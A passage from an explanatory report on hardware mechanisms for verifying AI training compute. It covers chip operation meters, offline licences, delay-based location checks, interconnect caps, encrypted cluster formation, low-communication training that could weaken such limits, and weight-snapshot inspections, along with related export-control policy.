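| One training run, plus 9 × 10²⁵ operations of inference for customers | 2 × 10²⁵ | European |
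| 22 separate training runs of equal size | 5 × 10²⁴ | None |
| Inference for customers only | No model trained | None |

To choose among these, the verifier must know which counts belong to which model. The chip could attach a job name to each count, but the host supplies the name. An operator could also spread one run over several data centres or cloud companies, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, so that no single verifier sees all the counts.

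The total is still useful as an upper limit. If S is the sum of all the owner's counts and E the computation that went into a model before the owner acquired it, then

model's total ≤ E + S

When E + S is below the threshold, the verifier doesn't need to know how the owner divided the work. At the rate used earlier, 400 trillion operations a second, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. An owner with fewer than about 7,900 such chips cannot reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, whatever it runs. If the chips somehow ran at their peak speed all year, the limit would be about 3,200 chips. A verifier could rule out many small owners from sales records, without a meter, if it knew that their models had no earlier training.

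### A licence that runs out

Offline licensing uses the chip's count of operations to limit how much work it can do. The chip works only while it has an unused licence, a small signed file that permits a set amount of work. "Offline" means the chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator. An owner whose chips are cut off from the internet could collect their identity numbers, email them to the regulator and load the licences by hand.

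CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would give this job to a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and licence were up to date. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that manufacturers could add to existing chips with a firmware update. It works as follows:

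1. The chip starts up, checks that its firmware is genuine and looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, carries a higher number than any licence it has used before, contains a sensible allowance and has the regulator's valid signature.
3. If the licence fails any of these checks, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute. If it passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
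4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Each licence names one chip, so an owner cannot use it on thousands of chips. Each also has a higher number than the last, so the owner cannot use it twice. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, because storing the remainder safely would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot.

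Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Every AI chip can count them, and a chip may have several clocks that can be compared for signs of tampering. But cycles measure how long a chip is in use, and the number of operations per cycle varies with the program. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six and a half days at 1.8 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100. In that time the chip would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations at the rate used earlier, but 5.6 × 10²⁰ at its peak speed. To guarantee a limit in FLOP, a regulator would have to assume the peak, so ordinary users would get less than half the operations their licences were meant to allow.

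That matters little for Petrie's own purpose, which is to switch chips on or off and to make stolen or smuggled ones useless. His design doesn't have to recognise any kind of work, so he expects it to be simpler than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. He estimates that a first version would take three months to develop and a sturdier one would take six.

### Sharing 10²⁶ operations among 100,000 chips

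Suppose the regulator wants to enforce the Californian figure and the meter counts operations. The regulator divides 10²⁶ FLOP equally among the company's 100,000 chips, so each licence allows 10²¹ FLOP. A chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would reach that limit in about 29 days. Even if every chip joined the same training run, a model that started from random weights could not exceed 10²⁶ FLOP under these licences.

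The allowance covers everything the chips do. If the company spends 80% of it on serving customers, its largest possible training run is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but all its chips still stop after 29 days. To keep the service running, the regulator has to issue new licences, and the limit on the size of a training run is then no longer guaranteed. A company that spent the whole first set on one run could use the second set to continue it, and by the end of the second month the model would have been trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator can renew safely only if it knows how the company used the first allowance, which the chips' counts don't show.

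Smaller licences would let the regulator intervene sooner, but it would still need to know when to intervene. If the regulator learns that a run is about to cross the threshold and refuses further licences, the chips can still use the ones they have. To keep that overrun below 1% of 10²⁶ FLOP, each licence could cover at most 10¹⁹ operations, or about seven hours' work, so the company would need roughly 350,000 licences a day.

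Today's chips may not be able to record that many licences. Petrie suggests marking used licences in the chip's eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, and he guesses that tens or hundreds of them are free. If each licence takes one fuse, 100 fuses would last 29 days with seven-hour licences. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to run for at least 18 days. Petrie also describes a version in which the chip sends the regulator a request containing a random number and waits for a signed reply. The chip then needs no record of past licences, so there is no limit on how many it can use, but it must contact the regulator regularly.

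The calculation also assumes that the regulator knows about every chip the company has. Suppose the company has another 20,000 chips without a licensing mechanism, perhaps because they are older or from another manufacturer. In the same 29 days, they could add 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the European threshold. False ownership records have a larger effect. If ten companies each appear to own 10,000 of the 100,000 chips, and the regulator allows each company 10²⁶ FLOP, every chip can run for 289 days instead of 29. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes that anyone can usually set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. *Secure, Governable Chips* calls for a way to track who owns data-centre chips, and for inspections where tampering is a concern.

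### A fixed cap on every chip

Some proposals, such as the per-chip FLOP caps of Al Ramiah and colleagues, would build a permanent limit into the chip. A cap low enough to stop a large run would also stop small ones, as the comparison of the 64-chip and 28,936-chip runs showed. A chip working continuously for five years at the rate used earlier performs about 6.3 × 10²² operations, so a lifetime cap would have to be at least that high to avoid restricting ordinary users. Together, 100,000 chips could then perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 63 runs at the Californian threshold.

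Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine their technical limits, including caps, with a system for tracing chips and a set of legal controls, and they consider all three necessary. Regulators would use a registry of chips and their owners to work out how many caps to add together, and production quotas would limit the number of chips. Regulators would also need to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. They could do so by changing the allowance in the next licence, but not if the cap was fixed at the factory.

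The limit could also apply to each training run instead of each chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), from the project behind the secure processors described earlier, lists among the policies its hardware might enforce a limit on a run's total FLOP and licences for computations in a particular size range. Either would match how the laws define their thresholds, and a company could keep serving customers after one of its runs reached the limit. But to measure a run's size, the chips would have to identify one another, merge their logs and have records of any earlier training.

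### Tampering with licensed chips

A licence can restrict a chip only if the firmware that checks it is secure. The H100 checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature and refuses any version older than a stored minimum. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's public documentation that the chip has the features his design needs, though he could not tell how much protected memory is free.

Even genuine firmware can contain a mistake. If the manufacturer signs a version with a flaw that disables the licence check, owners can keep using it on any chip where the minimum version stored on the chip still permits it. Nvidia made this kind of mistake when it accidentally released a driver that unlocked mining. The remedy is to raise the minimum on every chip and have each chip confirm the change in a signed report before it receives more licences. A thief who stole the regulator's signing key could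 also produce unlimited licences, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, for example two out of three.

Physical attacks are possible but costly, because they have to be repeated on each chip. If defeating one chip's meter took a technician a full working day, preparing the 28,936 chips in the run described earlier would occupy about 125 technicians for a year. A company would struggle to keep this secret from inspectors, but a government might manage it. Petrie's firmware version offers no protection against physical attacks.

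CNAS recommends introducing protection in stages. Early firmware licences could be an extra precaution on chips already bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Chips designed to show visible signs of any tampering would come next, in places inspectors can visit. Chips that resist tampering well enough to need no inspections would come last. In January 2024, the think tank estimated that leading manufacturers could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Commercial chips already use a milder form of licensing. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to unlock features of processors they own.

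### Measuring distance by delay

Most of the political interest in these mechanisms has come from export controls rather than compute thresholds. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips through companies in other countries. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

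A chip can help to prove that it has not moved. A server at a known location sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so

distance ≤ 300 × t / 2 kilometres

If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip that answers a Kuala Lumpur server that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen. Timing the chip's answers to several servers narrows the area further.

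Internet traffic takes indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign, so the true distance is usually much smaller than this limit. Some methods use typical internet delays to estimate the distance more closely, but they are easier to fool. O'Gara and colleagues note that an operator with a private cable could answer faster than usual and make the chip appear closer than it is. Delaying the answer gains the operator little, because a regulator can treat any chip it cannot place as being in a forbidden country. The most serious attack is to copy the private key to a second chip, which answers from the permitted location while the first one works elsewhere.

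Satellite navigation signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Antennas outside the building and authenticated signals could overcome some of these problems, at extra cost.

A location check establishes none of the four facts. The exchange would be the same if the chip were training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. A chip that stays in Malaysia may also be used by a developer anywhere in the world, which Commerce Department rules on remote access now govern. The check could still support a licensing system by showing regulators that an owner's registered chips are where the owner claims.

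### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require manufacturers to equip high-performance AI chips with "chip security mechanisms" before exporting them. Manufacturers would have 180 days to comply after the bill became law.

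The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. It was then one of three chip security measures the Senate was considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to the news site Infobae, which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The chip bill would require a way of knowing where chips are, which could be site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. *MIT Technology Review* describes the signals as the hardest of the three to evade. The system would report a chip's location but could not switch off a chip found in the wrong country.

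### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has also built its own location service. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. Just before its release, TRT World described it as optional software that would use the security features of Nvidia's newest chips and estimate their location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

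Nvidia has since announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use the tool. The tool verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

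The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as a single frontier developer may use for one training run. It collects telemetry for the customer, but the audits CBS News describes concern only the chips' identity and location. An auditor would learn that a provider still had its 10,000 chips in the right building, but not what they had computed. If a smuggler removed some chips and they stopped reporting, the auditor would notice that they were missing but not learn where they had gone.

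### Objections from industry and China

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups asked Congress to reconsider the Act's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to study their feasibility first. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its own tool already indicates which country a chip is in, which suggests that the basic method can work.

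Criticism of the 180-day deadline is more reasonable, since major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. Petrie, who works at the Future of Life Institute, replies that the key needed for location checks is already inside Nvidia's processors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, estimates that manufacturers could introduce the system in as little as six months. It estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Nvidia has published no figures of its own to compare with these outside estimates.

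Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. In October 2026, it called the known diversion of controlled chips insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. Both claims could be true, because $1 billion is small compared with a national industry but would still buy a large cluster. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that sum would buy about 33,000 chips, more than the 28,936 in the run described earlier.

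China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, giving the United States hidden access to the chips. Nvidia denied it and said that its chips have no "kill switches" and that it considers such features a bad idea. Supporters of the Act reply that a delay measurement doesn't require a back door or a kill switch, or reveal the chip's data or exact position. Nvidia still worries that it would lose customers who distrust tracked chips, and critics of the Act warn that foreign buyers might turn to Huawei. In 2025, Huawei was far behind in both the quality and quantity of its chips, so few large buyers could have switched at once.

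The reply about kill switches does not apply to licensing. CNAS argues that licences need no secret monitoring, and it distinguishes them from the Clipper chip, an American encryption device with a back door that gave officials access to private data. But if a chip stops working when its licence runs out, whoever issues the licences can switch it off by not renewing. A Chinese buyer would need a new licence from an American regulator every few weeks. O'Gara and colleagues raise the possibility that several parties could issue licences jointly. If both governments had to sign, each could stop the other's chips by refusing.

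Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. As he has described it, the licence would permit a chip to run but would not limit the number of operations. A regulator could use it to disable a smuggled chip, which is not possible under the Chip Security Act. To enforce a compute threshold, the regulator would also have to set an allowance of operations and, at each renewal, find out which model the previous allowance was used for.

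## Limits on how many chips can be joined

The counts that a licensed chip reports don't show which other chips worked on the same model, which is the third of the four facts. Several proposals approach it through the interconnect. In ordinary large-scale training, chips exchange gradients at every step. If a chip could exchange data quickly only with authorised partners, it could take part only in runs of an authorised size. The most that a run could reach would then be

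total = number of joined chips × operations per chip per second × seconds

At the earlier rate of 400 trillion operations a second per chip, 72 joined chips would need about 11 years to reach the European threshold and 110 years to reach the Californian one. About 790 chips could reach the European threshold in a year. Unlike a cap on each chip's operations, a limit on joining chips doesn't restrict small runs. A company could own 100,000 chips in groups of 72 and use all of them to serve customers, because copies of a model that answer different customers don't need to exchange data.

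### The A800

The United States has already tried to control AI chips through their links. In October 2022, its export rules began to require a licence for chips sent to China that reached or exceeded both of two limits. The first was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. The second was 600 gigabytes a second over the chip's links, in both directions combined. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, since it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

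Nvidia then made the A800 for the Chinese market. It had the same arithmetic speed, but its links carried only 400 gigabytes a second. Because it was under one of the two limits, Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

The slower links probably slowed training on the A800 only slightly. If a chip spends 10% of each training step waiting for its links, cutting their speed by a third makes that part 1.5 times as long and the whole step 5% longer. Software can reduce the delay by transferring data while the chip calculates. The reduction affected only NVLink traffic inside each server. Traffic between servers goes through network cards, so a buyer could still join thousands of A800s.

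CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Commerce Department came to believe such chips could offer "nearly comparable" training capability. In October 2023 the department dropped link speed from its test. The new, simpler test, published in the Federal Register (2023), uses a chip's performance score, its performance for its area, and whether the maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Data-centre chips with scores as low as 1,600 can now need a licence if their performance for their area is high enough. CSET suggests officials worried that Chinese companies would train large models on greater numbers of weaker chips.

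The 2022 limit applied to the speed of each chip's links, regardless of how many chips they connected to. Both versions of the rule add chips' scores together only when a manufacturer puts them on one circuit board, so the combined score doesn't include chips that a buyer later joins with cables. A later rule on sales of H200-class chips to China limits performance and memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware. It also restricts shipments of each product to half the American volume, which limits the number of chips in China but not the number in any one cluster.

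### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

The RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues also proposed restricting which chips can be joined, an approach called "fixed set". In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a pod contains a fixed group of chips authorised in advance to connect only with each other. Links inside the pod are fast, while those out of it are slow. Each chip relies on a root of trust, a small protected part of the hardware that holds the chip's keys and checks its firmware. The chip stops working if it detects altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod.

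A group of chips can run inference over much slower outside links than it needs for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient is 1.34 terabytes. A group that sends and receives that much every ten seconds needs about 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, they assume that each chip handles about 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, so a group of 72 chips needs only 1.4 megabytes a second. A limit set anywhere between these two rates would stop ordinary training across groups without affecting inference customers.

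A fixed set permanently limits what its owner can do, so O'Gara and colleagues describe an alternative, the adjustable cap. Each chip has its own cryptographic identity, and two chips verify each other's identities before exchanging data. Once a chip reaches its cap, it accepts no more connections. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change the cap. Chips check the cap periodically and cut connections if the regulator has lowered it. A company might begin with permission to join 500 chips and later get permission to join 5,000, without replacing any hardware.

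A cap on the number of partners would not limit the size of the cluster, though. In the ring described earlier, each server sends data to one neighbour and receives it from another, whether the ring has 8 servers or 3,617, so a cap of two partner servers would permit a ring of any length. To limit the cluster, the cap has to cover every chip that can be reached through a chain of connections, and no chip can count those from its own links alone.

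### What network equipment can see

Counting chips from the network equipment instead doesn't solve this. O'Gara and colleagues observe that network cards and switches, like the host, have direct information only about their own connections.

Suppose every switch has 64 ports, and the switches nearest the chips use 32 for chips and 32 for other switches. One more layer of switches allows a network of up to 2,048 chips, and two more layers allow up to 65,536. The switches nearest the chips have the same 64 cables in both networks, so their cables don't show how large the network is. These switches can also read the addresses on the traffic they forward, but the addresses are not a reliable guide to the network's size. When chips pass data around a ring, most of the addresses belong to near neighbours, and the operator assigns the addresses.

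A switch therefore has much the same limitation as the single chip in the two training runs compared earlier. Its records can be accurate and still be consistent with clusters of very different sizes. To determine a cluster's size, somebody has to combine the records of many devices into a map of the whole network.

Operators already have such maps because they need them to run a cluster. Nvidia sells management software that shows how chips and switches are connected. These maps may be enough for a verifier if the operator cooperates. If the operator doesn't, O'Gara and colleagues doubt that regulators could rely on the software, since the operator may be able to tamper with it cheaply. Data centres also vary in layout and suppliers, so a single monitoring tool might not work in all of them.

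### Exchanging keys only with authorised chips

Encryption offers a way to draw the map without trusting the operator's software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls its version encrypted cluster formation. It is part of the FlexHEG design (for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees") and uses the secure processors described earlier, each placed on the only path by which data can enter or leave its chip. The chips form a cluster as follows:

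1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, using each chip's identity number.
2. Each secure processor reads the declaration and lists the chips to which its own chip will send data.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority replies with a signed approval and the recipients' public keys, and can attach limits on bandwidth or time.
4. Each secure processor generates a random session key, which it will use to encrypt everything its chip sends.
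5. It encrypts the session key separately with each recipient's public key and sends it to them. Only a chip with the matching private key can recover it.
6. The recipients recover the session key, check the approval if the rules require it, and load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

The chips need the slow public-key encryption only at the start. After that, they use AES-GCM, a much faster method in which sender and recipient share one key. AES-GCM also lets the recipient detect any change to the data in transit.

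An operator can still plug an unauthorised chip into the same switch, and the chip may receive the cluster's traffic. But without the session keys it cannot read the data, and the other chips will reject anything it sends. The limit then depends on which chips hold the keys, and that is much easier to control than which chips are connected by cable.

The authority can also use the approvals to map which chips are able to work together, among those that have secure processors. In a ring of 3,617 servers, each server's request names only the next server, but the authority can follow the requests from one server to another until it has the whole ring. The approvals don't show which chips are working on the same model, because a cloud company might connect thousands of chips and then run many unrelated jobs on them. To find that out, the verifier would need the operation logs described earlier,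 which travel with the data from chip to chip.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also describes a version without an outside authority, in which each secure processor looks up public keys in a local table. This version protects the data equally well, and an operator that distrusts the regulator may prefer it. But it doesn't give the regulator a list of connections, so the regulator can't use it to learn the size of the cluster.

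By the same paper's estimate, encrypting all NVLink traffic would take only about 3% of an H100's computing power if the chip's ordinary circuits did it. Encrypting the link to the host would take about 0.5%, and encrypting everything sent to and from memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the work with almost no delay. The H100 already has such circuits for its link to the host, and according to the paper, which dates from April 2025, Nvidia had suggested that its next generation, Blackwell, might encrypt NVLink as well.

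### What a few compromised devices could do

Each sender in the FlexHEG design uses one session key for all its recipients. This saves a lot of work when a chip sends the same data to many others, but an attacker who breaks into one recipient can read the sender's traffic or forge its messages. Forgery would be harder if the sender occasionally signed with its private key. Some switches do part of the averaging, so they would have to decrypt the data and would need their own secure processors.

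More seriously, an attacker doesn't have to defeat every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges, carrying averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. Defeating the licences on all 28,936 chips in the run described earlier would take about 125 technicians a year. If the same chips were in pods of 72 and one compromised device per pod was enough, two technicians working at the same pace could open the 402 devices needed within a year.

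A limit must also cover every route by which data can leave the pod, including the host computer as well as the chips' own links. The host route is slower, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding delay to make it less useful. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared network cards, including wireless ones.

### Replacing failed chips

Chips in large clusters break regularly, so a group cannot keep the same chips permanently. If 5% of chips fail each year, the chance that all 72 chips in a pod survive the year is 0.95⁷², or about 2.5%. After five years, the pod would have lost about 16 chips. At that rate, the 28,936 chips in the earlier run would need about four replacements a day.

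As chips fail, a fixed set that never accepts new ones would shrink until it was useless, but accepting them too easily would defeat the limit. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement among the open research questions. A regulator has to be sure that each new chip replaces an old one and that the old one is broken. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as failures and collect the replacements.

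The adjustable cap and encrypted clusters make it easier to replace a chip, because the authority can remove one identity from the list and add another. The chips in the cluster would also need new session keys, since the removed chip still has the old ones. Slow approvals would hold up a run with four replacements a day, so the authority's system would have to respond quickly at all hours.

Sealed enclosures make chips harder to repair. The FlexHEG design encloses the chip and its secure processor to detect tampering, and opening the enclosure for maintenance would undermine that protection. The designers suggest sealing spare chips inside so that the system can keep working when some chips fail. Spares suit systems like Nvidia's NVL72, where 72 chips connect through central switches, better than Google's systems, where each chip connects to its neighbours in a grid and a failed chip complicates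 the routes around it. Larger enclosures are quicker to design, but they are more likely to contain a failed chip, and an attacker who opens one gets access to more chips.

### The state of prototypes

Bandwidth limits are more developed than encrypted clusters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a system of two servers, each with two A100s, joined by an ordinary Ethernet cable. Software on each server recorded how much data the server sent and received. When the four chips trained language models, traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Text generation used about 10 kilobytes a second.

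The chosen limit was 1 megabyte a second, with a separate alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. Among the permitted workloads, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second with one request every two seconds. A faster server generating images might well exceed the limit, so it would have to rise with the speed of the hardware.

Loading a model normally takes far more bandwidth than the limit allows. A model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or passing new models through a server that the verifier trusts. They add that loading moves data in only one direction, while averaging gradients moves it both ways.

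They describe their system as trivially spoofable, because the operator controls the software that takes the measurements. They also did not test non-AI work, such as weather simulation, which can need heavy traffic between servers. In a separate 2026 project, Amodo built a limiter into network cards that have their own processors. An operator would find this limiter harder to alter than ordinary software.

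Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG system. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, built around a modified network card. It estimates that designing the secure processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and that adapting existing methods for the sealed enclosure would take 2 to 10 person-years. If the parts fit easily into existing data centres, deployment could take two to four years. If not, deployment would have to wait until chip manufacturers included the parts in new models. Data-centre companies with their own network hardware might also have to replace it at considerable cost.

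### Training that communicates rarely

All these limits depend on a large run needing fast links between its chips. DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, reduces that need. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains it separately for a long time before sharing results with the other groups.

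Suppose that there are K groups, and that all of them start with the same weights, w. They repeat two stages:

1. Inner steps. Each group trains its copy on its own data for H ordinary steps, using the fast links inside the group. Group k ends up with its own weights, wₖ.
2. Outer step. Each group calculates how far its weights have moved, w − wₖ. The groups average these differences and use the average as if it were a gradient, to update the original w. Every group then starts again from the new weights.

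In the simplest form of the outer step, the new weights are the average of all the groups' weights. DiLoCo normally uses an update that also takes earlier outer steps into account. Either way, the groups have to communicate only once every H steps instead of at every step.

By the ring formula given earlier, a copy in a large run sends about twice the size of its gradient at each exchange. If G is that size and each step takes t seconds, then

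average traffic per copy = 2G / (H × t)

For a model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each, G is 140 gigabytes. With ten-second steps, the traffic is as follows:

| Steps between exchanges | Time between exchanges | Average traffic sent per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 28 GB/s |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 280 MB/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 56 MB/s |
| 28,000 | 3.2 days | 1 MB/s |

With 500 steps between exchanges, the average traffic is less than half of what a one-gigabit office internet connection can carry. Variants of DiLoCo reduce the traffic further by sending less precise numbers, or spread it out by exchanging different parts of the model at different times.

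Sarbakysh and Moskvin used DiLoCo to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on their two servers, which exchanged results every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training easily, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, compared with 10 kilobytes a second for text generation.

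A monitor only raises an alarm, whereas a hard limit also slows the exchange. At 1 megabyte a second, sending 16 gigabytes of results for this model would take about four and a half hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say a developer could accept the delay and train for longer, but they expect a reasonable limit to slow training by a factor of about 100. They tried only a basic version of DiLoCo and don't rule out that later methods will need less traffic than the limit allows.

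### What training across sites costs

Developers have used this kind of training outside the laboratory. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a form of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design for verifying how data centres use their chips, cites reports that the chips training INTELLECT-1 reached 36% to 41% of their peak speed. The chips that trained the largest version of Llama 3, in a conventional cluster, reached 38% to 43%. Slow links between the sites therefore reduced the chips' speed only slightly.

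Between exchanges, the copies of the model diverge as each learns from different data, and averaging them may give a worse model than averaging at every step would have. A developer might then need more tokens to reach the same quality. Utilisation doesn't measure this loss, because the chips perform the extra operations as fast as any others.

INTELLECT-1 was also small compared with a frontier run. It took about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the formula C ≈ 6ND, roughly 1/170 of the European threshold and 1/1,700 of the Californian one. The hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model in the first section would take 600 times as much. At around 16 bytes per parameter, training INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters needed about 160 gigabytes of memory, which fits easily on one eight-chip server. Each site could hold a complete copy of the model, so only the occasional exchanges between sites had to cross the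 internet.

### How much this weakens the limits

Lucid Computing, which is developing its own verification system, argues that limits can still make frontier training impractical if the pods are small. Its design gives each pod 72 chips and a total of 13.5 terabytes of memory, enough to serve a model with 6 trillion parameters. Training a model ten times larger would require 480 terabytes at 8 bytes per parameter, or the memory of about 36 pods. At 16 bytes, it would take about 71 pods. DiLoCo doesn't help here because it assumes that each group of chips can hold a whole copy of the model. The copy would have to be split between pods, and its parts would have to exchange data over the slow links many times in every training step.

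Some methods train a model in sections on distant machines, and each section has to send its results to the machine holding the next. Lucid would obstruct this by sending every incoming request to a random pod, so that a pod could not choose which other pod received its output. The company estimates that, with the restrictions, the larger model would need at least 350 times as many chips or 350 times as long. An AI system generated the analysis behind this figure, and nobody has built or attacked the design. The estimate also depends on the cap, which Lucid sets at 125 megabytes a second per pod. A cap ten times higher would reduce the multiple from 350 to 35.

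The weak point of this approach for enforcing compute thresholds is that a model can cross one without being larger than today's models. Training a 400-billion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter takes about 6.4 terabytes of memory, so a copy fits in one of Lucid's pods. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would take just over 10²⁶ FLOP, which 40 pods could complete in 100 days at the speed Lucid assumes. Lucid accepts that its design gives weaker assurance for models smaller than the current frontier.

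The cap then determines how often the 40 pods could average their results. Each exchange would involve about 1.6 terabytes per pod. At Lucid's cap this would take 3.6 hours, or about 1,300 ten-second steps, less than three times the interval in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test. Random routing might make the exchange harder, but much less than it would for a split model, because every pod needs the same averaged weights. At 1 megabyte a second, one exchange would take 18.5 days, so the pods could average only about five times during the whole run.

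A verifier would prefer the lower cap, but permitted work may exceed it. According to Lucid's analysis, a busy pod needs 5 to 6 megabytes a second for text and 30 to 60 when customers send many images. An operator that served only text could therefore accept a much lower limit than one that served images. Setting the limit would then require knowing what the operator serves, which brings back the first of the four facts.

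O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about the future. They expect that if decentralised training becomes good enough to produce models of concern, it will weaken cluster limits and workload reports the most, because a verifier may not be able to tell how large the effective cluster is. It would affect licences and location checks less. The clusters might be in different countries or belong to different companies, so more owners would have to accept monitoring. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud accounts.

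Reinforcement learning may already be a larger gap than DiLoCo. Chips that generate rollouts need the latest weights from time to time, but they send back mainly text. A pod could do this work while staying under almost any limit on outgoing data. At Lucid's cap, each new set of weights for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 19 minutes to arrive. The weights would move only into the pod, like the model loading for which Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an exception. They leave reinforcement learning to future work and warn that the mechanism may not be effective against it.

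Encrypted clusters with operation logs depend less on how often chips communicate, because the logs travel with the data whether chips exchange it every ten seconds or every three days. The difficulty is data from outside the system, such as averaged weights that have passed through an ordinary computer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that delaying outside data by a few seconds could discourage developers from secretly combining parallel runs. Such a delay would severely slow chips that exchange gradients at every step, but DiLoCo goes 83 minutes between exchanges, so a five-second delay would lengthen the run by only 0.1%. To discourage runs like this, the delay would have to last for hours, or an auditor would have to establish where the data came from.

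## Weight snapshots kept for inspectors

The mechanisms described so far are meant to recognise, count or limit computation while it is running. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should only store evidence, in the form of a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and that an inspector should later use the developer's records to interpret it.

A chip used for training always holds an up-to-date part of the model. The values in that part depend on the starting weights, the training data, the order of the data and the settings of the run. Even if each weight were rounded to a single bit, a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of values, so two different training histories are very unlikely to produce the same part.

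### From the chip to the inspector

The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, the firmware pauses the chip and copies its share of the weights to the developer's own storage.
2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy, which changes completely if any weight changes. It saves the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspector trusts.
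3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order used, and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of chips and their owners, and reads the hashes stored on them.
5. For each hash, the developer provides a transcript of the training that produced those weights. The inspector tests whether the transcript is genuine and whether the training it describes broke any rules.

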